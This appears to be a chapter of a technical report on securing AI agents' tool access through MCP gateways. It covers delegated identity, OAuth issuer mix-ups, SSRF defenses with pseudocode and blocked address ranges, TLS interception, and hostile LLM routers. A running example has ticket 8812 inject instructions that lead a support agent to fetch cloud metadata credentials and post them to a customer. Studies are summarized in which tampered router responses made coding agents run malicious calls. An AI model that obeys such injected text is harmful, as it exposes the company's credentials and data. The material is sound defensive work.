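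With delegated identity, the vendor applies Maya's own permissions, so she can't read the legal complaints even if the gateway has no rule against it. Those permissions also limit what a hostile ticket can make the agent read from the help desk.

Maya needs an account with the vendor, though, and token exchange works only if the vendor's authorization server accepts tokens from the company's login service. If it doesn't, she can log in to the vendor once and let the gateway store the resulting token. If that token has no `act` field, the vendor's log may look as though Maya read the ticket herself.

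When the agent works through tickets overnight, there may be no employee whose identity it should use. Giving the agent its own service account, limited to open tickets, reflects that situation more accurately than using the token of whoever set up the job.

### A company-wide gateway in production

Kumar and colleagues' gateway serves a company's entire workforce and sits in front of dozens of MCP servers. The paper does not name the company, but two of its three authors have PayPal email addresses. Before the gateway, each team chose its own authentication. Some servers had none, some shared a single API key among all callers, and a few used full OAuth. Finding out who had used which tool meant combining incompatible logs from a dozen systems, and removing a departing employee meant contacting every server's team.

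Callers now authenticate to the gateway through the company's single sign-on, and the gateway finds the right credential for each server. The servers use a shared library to verify tokens from the gateway. For a security review, a single query of the gateway's log showed what every agent had done for every user in the previous month. An administrator can also revoke a person's access centrally.

The design treats people and automated callers differently, even though both use the same server address. One example is an Office 365 server that summarizes an employee's mail on request and compiles a team calendar every night. The employee can complete an interactive login, which yields a token in their name. The nightly job can only get machine credentials, and the gateway refuses any of its requests that need a user's identity. Without that separation, a configuration mistake could let the job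 read someone's mailbox.

There are three main routes through the gateway:

| Caller | What the caller presents | What the gateway attaches |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | A session handle that the gateway issued after login | The employee's own token, which stays at the gateway |
| Automated job | A machine token | An API key that administrators gave the gateway in advance |
| Employee who uses a service account | A session handle | The service account's credential, after a check that the employee may use it |

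The session handle needs the same protection as a token because it lets a client call tools as the employee, though it works only at the gateway.

The check in the last row prevents a confused deputy, because without it anyone who could reach the tool would get the service account's full powers. But it covers only whether Maya may use the account. Kumar and colleagues leave decisions about individual records to the upstream, which applies the service account's permissions. Nobody checks whether Maya may read a particular ticket, so everyone entitled to the account gets the same access.

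The way automated callers log in is also questionable. They send a service account's password directly, a method that OAuth 2.1 drops, and MCP bases its authorization rules on OAuth 2.1. A company that copies the design should probably switch to OAuth's client credentials method, which is meant for machines.

The paper recounts experience and does not measure how often the checks stopped misuse. It reports that the cryptography was easier than the organizational work. Every server team had to be persuaded to give up its own login system, and the identity team had to enable token exchange, which it had never needed before.

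### Servers that cannot tell callers apart

Central authentication matters more because many tool servers do not check their own callers. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,137 MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. It looked for "caller identity confusion", where a server treats permission that one caller obtained as permission for every caller. One Slack server, for instance, logs in at start-up with a powerful token and uses that token for every later call, regardless of who makes it.

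The researchers' program traced the code from each tool call to sensitive operations, such as running a command or opening a file, and looked for an authorization check between the two. Where the code left this unclear, the program called the tool to see whether the call succeeded. It found 2,846 servers (46.4%) insecure. Some had no check, some checked once and stored the result, and others checked inconsistently.

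In a separate analysis of 87 popular projects, each with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, the researchers found 8 with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

The 46.4% measures how developers write servers, not how many an attacker could exploit. The attack requires a server that the attacker can reach, and the sample consists of source code rather than live deployments. Over stdio, a server has only one client, so reusing one credential for every call is normal. The exact share is also uncertain because the paper's breakdown lists 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 of the sample without either label.

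The same code becomes dangerous when someone puts a local server on a network, for example to share it with a team. A gateway can supply the missing check if it authenticates each caller and the server accepts connections only from the gateway. In the Slack case, the gateway could identify who posted a message, but Slack would still record the one account.

### Keeping issuers apart

A gateway must also track which server issued each of its codes and credentials, because each upstream may have its own authorization server. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* points out that an MCP client may be registered with a dozen of these servers at once. In a mix-up attack, a malicious authorization server gets the client to send it a code that an honest one issued. According to Lauber's *Mix Up Attacks in MCP*, the attack requires a client that deals with several authorization servers and uses the same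 return address for all of them.

A separate return address for each issuer would solve the problem, but a client ID metadata document is fixed and cannot list them all. *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) therefore proposed a check, which the 2026 revision adopted. Before the gateway sends Maya's browser to log in, it records which issuer it expects. The authorization server should include its own identifier, `iss`, when it returns the code. If the two values differ by even one character, the gateway must discard the response without sending the code anywhere.

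The gateway must also reject a response without `iss` if the expected server advertises that it includes one. If the server does not advertise this, the login continues without `iss`. In a mix-up attack, the expected server is the malicious one, and it can avoid the check by not advertising `iss` support. Protection therefore depends on the honest server including `iss`, which the specification only recommends. A later revision will probably make this mandatory.

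The gateway also has credentials that identify the gateway itself. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* requires clients to store these credentials under the issuer they came from and never use them with another. If the help-desk server points to a new authorization server, the gateway must not present its old credentials there, which helps protect them if an intruder has changed the address to collect them. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that OAuth deployments have recognized these practices for years and that the revision clarifies how they apply to MCP.

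### Where to keep the credentials

When the gateway holds the vendor credentials, hostile text such as ticket 8812 cannot make the agent reveal a key, because the agent never had one. The text can still cause the agent to request calls that the gateway will make with that key. Keeping credentials at the gateway also lets the company replace one without touching every machine that runs an agent.

However, a single intrusion at the gateway can expose every employee's access to every connected service. The access stored there also tends to grow. When a call needs more permission, the Model Context Protocol recommends that the client request the new permissions along with all those it requested before, so that earlier operations keep working. A gateway that stores Maya's tokens for months could end up holding every permission her agent has ever needed, including those for tasks she finished long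 ago.

For the support agent, central storage still seems better than giving the agent the keys, provided the gateway stores as little as it can. If the vendor supports token exchange, the gateway can request a short-lived token for Maya when she makes a call and discard it afterwards. If the vendor offers only service accounts, the company can create several with narrow permissions, such as one for ordinary tickets and another for legal complaints. The gateway checks who may use each account, so Maya can't reach the complaints even though the vendor doesn't know who she is.

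## Server-side request forgery through tools and proxies

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a program send a request to a destination that the attacker chose but could not reach directly. The attack requires a program that can reach the target, a way for the attacker to choose where the program sends a request, and a target that trusts requests because of where they come from. Many internal services meet this last condition because they answer anyone who can reach them. The risk is similar to that of a gateway using its credentials for the wrong person, except that the attacker exploits the program's place on the network.

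The best-known target is the metadata service that cloud providers offer to each machine they rent out. A program on the machine can request details about it from the service, and the response can include temporary cloud credentials. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all put this service at 169.254.169.254, a link-local address that works only from the machine itself or its immediate network. Someone who opened this address at home would get nothing useful, but a tool server on a cloud machine might get credentials. Some metadata services require a special header, which protects them from tools that can only send a plain request.

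### Three entry points

The most obvious way to forge a request is through a web address in a tool argument. A fetch tool takes an address from the model, and the tool server sends the request. The attacker doesn't need permission to call the tool, because text in a ticket may be enough to make the model call it. The `epwforge` flaw that Padilla confirmed was of this kind.

An attacker who runs a tool server can instead supply addresses during OAuth discovery, the process by which a client finds out where to log in. According to Model Context Protocol, the client follows a chain of addresses:

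1. The server refuses a request and gives the address of a metadata document in the `resource_metadata` field of its reply.
2. That document lists the authorization servers that can issue tokens.
3. The authorization server publishes the addresses for logging in and for obtaining a token.

A malicious server can supply an internal address at any of these steps, and the client sends the request before the agent calls any tool. Some of these requests are POSTs, which can change data on an internal service as well as read it. The attacker may not receive the response directly, but the client's error messages can reveal what it found.

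If the company's gateway handles the vendor logins, it also follows these addresses from a more sensitive part of the network than an employee's laptop. A gateway that accepts client ID metadata documents faces the same problem from its own clients, because it must fetch a document from whatever address a new client supplies.

The third entry point is the proxy's own upstream address. Some proxies take this address from the incoming request or from a setting that ordinary users can edit, so an attacker can make the proxy itself send the forged request.

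| Entry point | Who chooses the address | Who sends the request | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool argument | Anyone who can call the tool or influence the model | The tool server | A gateway or wrapper that recognizes the address; an egress proxy around the tool server |
| OAuth discovery | Whoever runs the tool server | The client, or a gateway that logs in for it | An egress proxy around the client or the gateway |
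| Upstream address | A client, or a user who can edit the setting | The proxy | The proxy's own address check; an egress proxy or firewall around it |

### One request under three arrangements

The company's earlier policy refused the fetch tool for ticket work. Suppose it now allows the tool because customers often send links to screenshots and error pages. It also replaces the outside provider with its own fetch server, on a second cloud machine whose credentials can read the company's stored files. A call to 169.254.169.254 would now target the company's credentials instead of the provider's, because that address always refers to the machine that sends the request.

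Ticket 8812 now tells the model to fetch an address on the metadata service and include the result in its reply.

Without a proxy, the model produces a `fetch_url` call and the client sends it to the fetch server. The fetch server requests the address and receives the machine's credentials, which it returns as the tool's result. The agent then posts them to the customer, who can try using them from their own computer until they expire.

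An MCP gateway in front of the fetch server can block any call whose argument contains `169.254.169.254` and log which agent made it. But the customer could link to a page on their own website that redirects to the metadata service. The gateway would approve that link, and the fetch server would follow the redirect without sending another MCP message. The gateway could still catch the credentials in the tool's result or the agent's reply, but only if it recognized them.

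An egress proxy between the fetch server and the network blocks the fetch server's attempt to connect to 169.254.169.254, whether the address came from the ticket or from a redirect. The proxy does this without any information about the ticket or the tool call.

The fetch server must not be able to bypass the egress proxy, but this is easy to get wrong for the metadata service's address. The setup in agentgateway's *Egress proxy* directs clients to the proxy with the `HTTPS_PROXY` environment variable. Most programs apply that variable only to `https` addresses, and the metadata service uses plain HTTP, so the request would bypass the proxy. A firewall elsewhere on the company's network would not help, because link-local traffic normally never reaches it. The company has to block the address on the machine itself or in the container's network settings.

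For this attack, the company should rely on the egress proxy and treat the gateway's rule as an extra defense. The rule is still useful because it links an attempt to a caller and a tool call, which the egress proxy cannot do.

### Why checking the text of an address is weak

The same IP address can be written in several ways. The loopback address 127.0.0.1 can also be written as 2130706433, a single decimal number, or as `::ffff:127.0.0.1`, which embeds it in an IPv6 address. Programs differ in which forms they accept, so a request gets through if it uses a form that the fetch server recognizes but the filter does not. Model Context Protocol advises developers not to write their own address checks, because attackers use octal, hexadecimal and embedded forms that such code often misses.

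A domain name is even less informative because its owner can point it at any address, including an internal one. Looking the name up before approving it helps only if the answer stays the same, but the owner can return a public address for the check and an internal one when the program connects. This form of DNS rebinding, unlike the attacks on local servers, does not require a victim's browser.

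Redirects cause a similar problem even if the name always resolves to the same address. The first address passes the check, and the server there replies with a redirect to a second, unchecked address.

A gateway is therefore poorly placed to judge an address, even if it looks up the name, because the fetch server will look up the name again later, on another machine and possibly through a DNS server that gives different answers. The program that opens the connection has to check the address it connects to.

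### Checking the address that the program connects to

The following pseudocode looks up each name once, checks the result and connects to the address it checked. It repeats this for every redirect.

```text
BLOCKED = [
  0.0.0.0/32,       # unspecified; can reach the local machine
  10.0.0.0/8,       # private
  100.64.0.0/10,    # shared by internet providers
  127.0.0.0/8,      # loopback
  169.254.0.0/16,   # link-local, including cloud metadata
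  172.16.0.0/12,    # private
  192.168.0.0/16,   # private
  ::/128,           # unspecified
  ::1/128,          # loopback
  fc00::/7,         # private
  fe80::/10         # link-local
]

function safe_fetch(url):
  repeat at most 5 times:
    target = parse(url)              # use a standard library
    if target.scheme is not "https": refuse

    addresses = resolve(target.host) # one lookup for this hop
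    if addresses is empty: refuse
    for address in addresses:
      if unmap(address) is in BLOCKED: refuse

    response = request(
      connect_to = addresses[0],     # no second lookup
      port = target.port,
      tls_name = target.host,
      host_header = target.host,
      path = target.path_and_query,
      follow_redirects = false)

    if response is not a redirect: return response
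    url = absolute(response.location, base = url)

  refuse                             # too many redirects
```

Most of the blocked IP ranges come from the Model Context Protocol. PromptGate, another gateway, also blocks 0.0.0.0 and the shared range 100.64.0.0/10, according to its *SSRF Protection* documentation.

Unusual spellings of an address no longer matter, because `resolve` turns any input it accepts into an IP address before the check. `unmap` extracts the IPv4 address from an IPv6 address that embeds one. The program connects to the address it checked but uses the original hostname for TLS, because the server's certificate would not match otherwise. Automatic redirects must be off, or the HTTP library could follow one before the program has checked it.

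Requiring `https` is useful for OAuth addresses because it blocks requests to the metadata service, which uses plain HTTP. It also blocks requests to internal services unless they use TLS with a certificate the client accepts. The Model Context Protocol recommends this requirement in production, with an exception for local addresses during development. A tool that fetches customers' links may also have to accept plain HTTP, and would then depend on the address check alone.

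The list of ranges is not complete. Some networks use other IPv6 ranges to carry IPv4 addresses, so a maintained library that identifies publicly reachable addresses is safer than a copied list. An internal service, such as an administration page that accepts connections only from the company's machines, can also have a public address. No list of reserved ranges includes that address, so the company has to add it.

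If a program sends its traffic through an egress proxy, it usually gives the proxy the hostname and lets the proxy look up the address. The program's own address check then applies to an address that it never connects to, so the proxy has to run the check.

### What an egress proxy can filter

If a program needs only a few destinations, an egress proxy can refuse every other name. Agentgateway supports two ways of doing this without decrypting traffic. In both, the client sends the proxy a `CONNECT` request that names the destination:

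| | Tunnel mode | Route mode |
|---|---|---|
| Name that the proxy checks | The server name at the start of the TLS connection | The name in the `CONNECT` request |
| Can the proxy require a password? | No | Yes |
| What the client receives for a blocked name | A TLS error | A 404 error |

In tunnel mode, the proxy also connects to the name it checked, so a client cannot bypass the check by naming an approved site in its `CONNECT` request and a different one in TLS. A blocked connection fails with a TLS error that looks like a certificate or network fault, which could waste an operator's time. In route mode, the operator has to set password checking to `strict`, because the default lets in clients that send no password.

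Neither mode reads the request inside the encrypted connection. If an approved site shares its servers with other sites, a client may be able to open a connection using the approved site's name and then request one of the others. The proxy can detect this by terminating TLS, but decrypting traffic does not restrict it. Agentgateway's sample configuration for inspecting all HTTPS traffic has no allow-list and permits every HTTPS destination.

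An egress proxy handles redirects to new hosts without special code, because the client has to open another connection for each one. But the allow-list must include those hosts. For example, a program that installs Python packages needs `files.pythonhosted.org` as well as `pypi.org`.

The company's fetch server cannot use a short allow-list because customers' links could lead anywhere. Its egress proxy has to allow public addresses in general and check each one after resolving the hostname. The Model Context Protocol suggests Smokescreen, an open-source egress proxy from Stripe, to block internal destinations during OAuth discovery. The same kind of proxy would suit the fetch server.

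### Proxies that choose the wrong upstream

A proxy that accepts any destination gives its clients access to everything it can reach. agentgateway's *Dynamic Forward Proxy (DFP)* describes a mode in which the gateway reads the destination from each request's `Host` header, looks up the name and forwards the request. Without restrictions on the destination, a client could reach the metadata service or the gateway's own administration interface, which listens on the loopback address.

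Version 1.7.0 of the gateway, released on 27 October 2026, blocks such requests to loopback and link-local addresses, according to Agent Security Index. The gateway checks the address after resolving the hostname and recognizes IPv4 addresses embedded in IPv6. It returns a 503 error for blocked requests.

The gateway blocks fewer addresses than the pseudocode lists. It allows private addresses because a gateway on Kubernetes, a system for running containers, normally has to reach other services in the same cluster. Anyone who can use a dynamic route may therefore be able to reach an internal service that has no login. The gateway also doesn't check upstreams that an administrator has written into its configuration, which seems reasonable because clients don't choose them.

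An administrator can turn the block off, but only for all dynamic routes on the gateway at once, so turning it off to reach one local service would also expose the metadata service. In that case, Agentgateway recommends limiting both the host names and the clients.

Envoy, an open-source proxy that many gateways build on, has a similar mode. Envoy's *Dynamic forward proxy* warns operators to assume that untrusted clients can reach any address the proxy can. It also warns that the owners of destinations may point their DNS records at internal addresses, and recommends firewalls and rules that deny by default. Envoy Gateway, which manages Envoy on Kubernetes, disables the feature that defines such destinations by default, according to its *Backend Routing*.

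An upstream address can also come from a saved setting. PolicyLayer's *FastGPT Stored MCP Tool URL SSRF* describes a flaw (CVE-2026-44284) in FastGPT, a platform for building AI applications. FastGPT rejected internal addresses when a user previewed or directly ran an MCP tool, but not when the user saved the tool's server address. A workflow later loaded the saved address, connected to it without a check and returned the response in its output. The attacker needed an account on the platform. Checking the address when the user saves it would give faster feedback, but the platform would still have to check it at every connection because the hostname could later resolve to a different IP address.

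### The Azure MCP Server flaw

Blocking requests to internal addresses would not have stopped attacks on the most prominent SSRF flaw in an MCP server. The flaw was in the Azure MCP Server, which lets agents work with resources in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) explains that an attacker who could interact with the agent could supply a web address where a tool expected an Azure resource identifier. The server then sent a request to that address and could include its managed identity token, the credential that Azure issues to the server. An attacker who controlled the address could capture the token and act with all of the server's permissions.

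Here the attacker could already reach the destination and wanted the credential that came with the request. The case falls outside the narrow definition of SSRF at the start of this section, but it fits the one that Securitricks' *CVE-2026-26118* (2026) reproduces from CWE, a public catalog of software weaknesses. Under that definition, a server has the weakness if it does not make sure a request goes to the expected destination.

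Dumbris, in *From Azure SSRF to RSAC Stage*, writes that the attack made the server request tokens from the metadata service, and that a gateway rule blocking 169.254.169.254 would have stopped it. Microsoft's advisory instead describes a request to the attacker's address with the token already attached. The rule would allow that request if the address were an ordinary public one.

A better defense is to have the server accept only a resource identifier and build the address itself, or check that the address belongs to the expected service before attaching a token. An egress allow-list could also help, but it should list the company's own resources where possible, because an entry for all of Azure's storage domains would include storage that an attacker can rent.

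Microsoft disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-26118, on 10 March 2026 and rated it 8.8 out of 10. Versions 1.0.2 and 2.0.0-beta.17 fix it. Microsoft knew of no attacks at the time and considered exploitation less likely. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced version 2.0 of the server and listed endpoint validation among its security improvements.

### How common the problem is

Public bug reports suggest that SSRF is a recurring problem in tools that open web pages. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, collects several of these reports. Three concern a fetch server in MCP's official repository of example servers. Attackers could reportedly misuse it through redirects and changing DNS answers. A fourth concerns Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets an agent control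 a browser. A forged request can do more damage there because the browser may already be logged in to internal websites.

Users filed these issues, and the draft does not show that the maintainers confirmed them. The draft was one person's proposal and expired on 3 December 2026 without becoming a standard, but its advice is sound. Servers should check addresses when they connect, not when they first read them, and should not follow redirects by default. The operating system or container should independently restrict outgoing traffic, so that a mistake in the server's code does not remove the only defense.

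Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, searched for flaws on a much larger scale, using the source code of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools, collected mostly from public directories. Their program located the code behind each tool and used a language model to look for paths from untrusted input to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or sending a network request. It discarded paths that failed a set of fixed checks and sketched an attack for each of the rest.

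The program produced 27,123 reports, of which 3,067 (11%) concerned SSRF. The researchers tested 150 reports of all kinds by hand and reproduced the predicted effect in 124. They do not say how many of those were SSRF reports, so we can't estimate from this how many of the 3,067 are real. The analysis also covers only code and not deployments. A fetch tool that accepts any address has a path from untrusted input to a network request by design, even if its operator has put it behind a strict egress proxy.

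Only 231 of the SSRF reports (8%) involved a chain of tools, compared with 31% of all reports. A check at the point where a single tool connects should therefore cover most of these flaws.

The other chains are harder for a gateway to stop, because a gateway that judges each call separately could approve every step. In one, a server blocked dangerous commands but also had a tool for writing files, so an attacker could write a script containing the forbidden command and then run it. In another, a browser tool opened the attacker's website, a second tool clicked the site's upload button, and a third supplied a private file from the user's machine.

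Zha and colleagues reproduced 19 of the 20 chains they tested, and none of the 19 worked when they ran only the last step. They looked only for chains within a single server, so their results would not include the attack in ticket 8812, which combines the file tool with the ticket tool.

### A fetch tool that needs some internal addresses

Blocking internal addresses is easy when a tool never needs them. But suppose the support staff want the agent to read the company's status page and internal manual, both at private addresses, with the same tool that opens customers' links. If the company removed the private ranges from the block list, ticket 8812 could direct the tool to any internal service. Exempting only the exact name, address and port of each page would be much safer, though the ticket could still make the agent open those two pages.

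Separate tools for public and internal pages would be better. The public fetch server can run on a machine with no route to the internal network and no cloud credentials, so a forged request can reach little. The internal tool can take the name of a page, such as `manual/refunds`, and build the address itself. The model may still pass the wrong page name, but it cannot send the request to a new destination.

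Some tools, such as one that helps IT staff diagnose network faults, need to reach almost any internal address. An address check cannot reliably distinguish a staff member's request from a forged one if both go to the same service, so the company has to change what the service trusts. If internal services require a credential for the employee behind the request, as with the delegated identity in the previous section, a request forged through hostile text can obtain only what that employee may see. The tool can also ask for approval before it opens an unfamiliar address, and it should show the employee the complete address. The metadata service should stay blocked, since a diagnostic tool rarely needs it.

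Separating the tools does not prevent the agent from leaking what it has read. The model could put a passage from the manual into a web address on the attacker's site and open it with the public tool. Every address check would allow this, because the destination is an ordinary public website. The gateway could refuse public fetches once the agent has opened an internal page, but it would have to identify which calls belong to the same task. The 2026 revision of MCP has no session that groups calls, so the host would have to send a task identifier with each one.

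## Man-in-the-middle risks and the proxy as a trusted party

The company's gateway now reads every ticket, holds the vendor credentials and controls which replies go out. An attacker who wanted to steal tickets or rewrite calls would want the same position between the agent and its tools. A security proxy and a man-in-the-middle both read messages in plaintext and can change them, so they differ only in whether they are authorized and how they use their access.

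### Position, authority and conduct

If the text of ticket 8812 changes between the vendor's database and the model, the change could have come from the vendor's server, an intruder on the network or the company's gateway.

| Who changed the text | Permission | What the client's certificate check finds |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's server | It writes its own results | A correct certificate for the vendor |
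| An intruder on the network | None from either end | A wrong certificate, if the client checks |
| The company's gateway | The company installed it to remove private data | A correct certificate for the gateway |

Of the intruder, the malicious server and the gateway, only the intruder is a man-in-the-middle. The malicious server is one of the two ends of the connection, so TLS carries its hostile text to the agent intact. The gateway sits between the two ends with the company's permission, but only for certain purposes. If its operator copies the tickets and sells them, the operator breaks the agreement with the company, but the agent's traffic looks the same as before.

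Researchers define "man-in-the-middle" differently. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls any router that terminates TLS a machine-in-the-middle "by design". *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for someone who defeats the connection's security, and describes a router's access as authorized. The narrower use is more helpful for choosing a defense, because fixing TLS stops an intruder but not a dishonest router.

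### What TLS protects and where it stops

When a client connects to `https://tickets.example.com`, the server presents a certificate, signed by a certificate authority, that ties this name to a public key. The client checks the signature against the root certificates on its machine and confirms that the certificate is current and names the right host. The server proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two sides agree on keys to protect their messages in transit.

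All of this applies to a single connection. A gateway that terminates TLS creates two:

```text
agent  <== TLS 1 ==>  gateway  <== TLS 2 ==>  help-desk vendor
                    (plaintext)
```

The agent's client receives and checks only the gateway's certificate, so the gateway has to check the vendor's. If an administrator has turned this check off, an intruder between the gateway and the vendor can read all their traffic, even though the agent's connection to the gateway is secure. Longer chains have the same problem. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* points out that a client configures only the first hop, so a router can pass traffic to another router that the user never chose.

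A gateway can use an ordinary certificate for its own address, but an egress proxy that decrypts traffic to other sites needs a certificate for the site the client is contacting, such as `pypi.org`. The proxy creates one on the spot and signs it with the company's own root certificate, which an administrator has installed on every machine. Anyone who steals the private key for that root can impersonate any site to those machines.

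Security products have a poor record at this. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric et al., 2017) identified intercepted web connections by comparing the browser each one named with the way it set up TLS, which an intercepting product usually does differently from the browser. The study found interception in 4% to 11% of connections, depending on where they were measured. Between 32% and 97% of the intercepted connections were less secure as a result. These figures predate the current version of TLS and don't measure today's gateways, but a company should still test the outgoing side of its proxy as carefully as the side its agents use.

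### How an intruder gets onto the path

A stdio connection has no network link to intercept, but anyone who can edit the start command can insert a program in front of the file server, just as the company inserts its wrapper. Encrypting the messages would not help, because the client would encrypt them for the inserted program. The defense here is managed configuration.

Over HTTP, an intruder usually depends on one of four faults:

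| Fault | Why the intruder can read the messages | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted link | Any machine on the route can read and change the traffic | Require `https`, including between the gateway and the servers behind it |
| Certificate checks turned off | The client encrypts its messages for whoever answers | Keep the checks on, and add a test server's certificate to the client's trusted list |
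| Substituted server address | The intruder has a valid certificate for the new address | Let only administrators set server addresses |
| Added root certificate | The client accepts certificates that the intruder made for any name | Restrict who can add root certificates, and review the list |

Disabled checks often begin with a developer who turns them off to get a test server working, and the setting then reaches production. Since every call still succeeds, nobody has a reason to look at the setting.

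A substituted address is harder to notice because TLS works correctly. Metere (2026) observes in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that a valid certificate for `evil.example` is still a valid certificate. Unlike an ordinary API key, an OAuth token limits the damage if the client requests it for the address it actually uses, because the token then has the wrong audience for the vendor.

A client can guard against an added root certificate by pinning, which means accepting only one particular key for the vendor. Pinning also blocks the company's own egress proxy if that proxy decrypts traffic, because such a proxy also relies on an added root certificate. The company then has to exempt the connection from decryption or give up pinning.

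### What routers have done to agents

The best evidence about dishonest intermediaries concerns routers between agents and model providers. For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought 28 routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify storefronts and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They used their own credentials as bait.

Nine of the 428 routers (2.1%), one of them paid, injected malicious code into responses. Seventeen (4.0%) touched the researchers' AWS keys, and one used a private key to take cryptocurrency. Fu and colleagues cite the study as finding 18 routers that abused credentials, apparently by adding the 17 and the one.

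Two routers tried to avoid detection. One made changes only after 50 earlier requests, and the other only in sessions that ran commands without the user's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. A short test would miss both, so the count of nine is probably too low. The sample came from resellers and public lists, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to gateways that companies run themselves.

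Liu and colleagues also set up weakly configured decoys to see who would use them. The decoys handled two billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking. An honestly run router can expose its users in the same way if it buys access from a source like these decoys.

A router can also answer with a different model from the one it advertises. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial model services in which 45.83% of endpoints failed a model identity test.

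Fu and colleagues measured what happens to a coding agent when its router is hostile. They built a router that altered responses in four ways:

- It replaced the whole response with a malicious tool call.
- It added a malicious call to the genuine ones.
- It inserted a malicious call and rewrote the explanation to match.
- It used the same model to regenerate the response, steering it toward the malicious call so that the wording stayed natural.

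The researchers wrote 400 malicious samples and tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Without extra defenses, all four had a defense success rate of 0% against every method. The agent receives only the router's version and has nothing to compare it with, so this result is not very surprising. The researchers controlled the router, so the test doesn't measure how often routers attack.

Two defenses helped protect Claude Code, but neither stopped every attack. One allowed only listed commands, but a permitted installation command can name a malicious package. The other had a language model review each response, but the model may miss a malicious call when the router has written a matching explanation. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that Liu and colleagues had similar results with a screen for unusual responses, which flagged 89% of plain injections but only about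 half of the evasive ones.

The support agent is somewhat better protected than a coding agent with a shell. If a dishonest router changed its `read_ticket` call to `delete_ticket`, the MCP gateway would refuse the call under the company's allow-list. The router could still rewrite the text of a `post_reply` call, which the allow-list permits. If different operators run the router and the gateway, one dishonest operator cannot defeat both.

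### Honest operators with compromised software

A company that runs its own router avoids a dishonest operator but still has to trust the software. Fu and colleagues report that in March 2026, attackers released two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Help Net Security adds that the code had access to every request and response on the affected systems.

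Flaws in legitimate versions can have similar effects. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* covers eleven LiteLLM security advisories, including one for a flaw that let any authenticated user, such as an ordinary employee, make the gateway send out its provider keys. This is a good reason to give the gateway keys with spending limits and narrow permissions, and to replace those keys as well as update the software after an intrusion.

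The intruder may also be inside the model provider. Dragos, an industrial security company, sent nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained unique links and working credentials, including keys to empty AWS accounts, so any use of them showed that someone had read the prompt. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew. In the largest breach, the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the keys within hours.

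OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, then removed three of them and withdrew the "Zero Data Retention" label from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. The company said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Dragos's own account, *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), also reports that some services ignored zero-retention settings. Such a setting is a promise about what the provider will store, and it cannot stop an intruder from copying a prompt while the provider processes it.

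### What a curious intermediary can infer

An intermediary can learn a lot about users even if it changes nothing and steals no credentials. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a tool server could infer a user's request from the tool descriptions, arguments and results in its own records. The server worked as intended and had no access to the request itself.

A language model guessed the purpose of each call from the tool's name and description, added details from the arguments, and corrected the guess using the result. It then combined the guesses for all the calls. The researchers used 1,043 simulated conversations and had three other language models judge whether each guess matched the original request. On average, 73% to 86% of the guesses matched, depending on which model made them.

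Some of these guesses required little inference. In the paper's main example, the agent passes the user's high blood pressure and prediabetes to a recipe tool as arguments. The conversations were also artificial, and the judges may be more generous than a person would be. Still, the study probably understates what a gateway could learn, because a real user's calls are often split among several servers, while the gateway receives all of them along with the employee's verified name.

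The support company could therefore keep the tool name and verdict for every call but delete the arguments and results after a short time. Investigators would have less evidence if they discovered an intrusion months later. The company could instead encrypt the older records and store the key where the gateway's administrators can't use it, which would preserve the evidence with less risk to employees and customers.

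### What each remedy proves

*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that detection alone cannot make routers trustworthy, and that defenses will work only if users, routers and providers each gain something by adopting them. Several cryptographic remedies exist, and they prove quite different things:

| Remedy | What a successful check proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | Each side of one connection holds the private key for its certificate | What either side does with the messages |
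| Signed tool definitions | The publisher approved this exact definition | Whether the tool behaves as described |
| Attested server admission | A trusted signer vouches for the server | What the server does after admission |
| Proxy in attested hardware | The proxy runs the program that the client expects | Whether that program is safe |
| End-to-end message signature | The signer approved this exact message | Who else has read it |

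Mutual TLS requires a certificate from the client as well as the server, so a thief with a stolen token cannot connect without the client's private key. The agent's certificate goes no further than the gateway, so the vendor still learns only that the company's gateway is calling. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending MCP so that each operation also carries details of identity, delegation and risk, backed by a registry of verified users, agents and tools. The paper supports this design with use cases and a list of the threats each part addresses, so the design's practical value is still uncertain.

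The publisher signs a tool's name, description and input schema, and the client verifies the signature before the model reads them. This stops an intruder or a dishonest gateway from poisoning a description. A malicious publisher can still sign a poisoned version, so the company also needs its own copy of the approved text.

Signing also limits what an honest gateway can do. If the publisher signs the whole tool list, the gateway cannot remove a forbidden tool without breaking the signature. Signing each definition separately solves this, but the client then cannot tell when a definition is missing. Oh's policy service, which adds "guardrail-verified" to every description, would break every signature.

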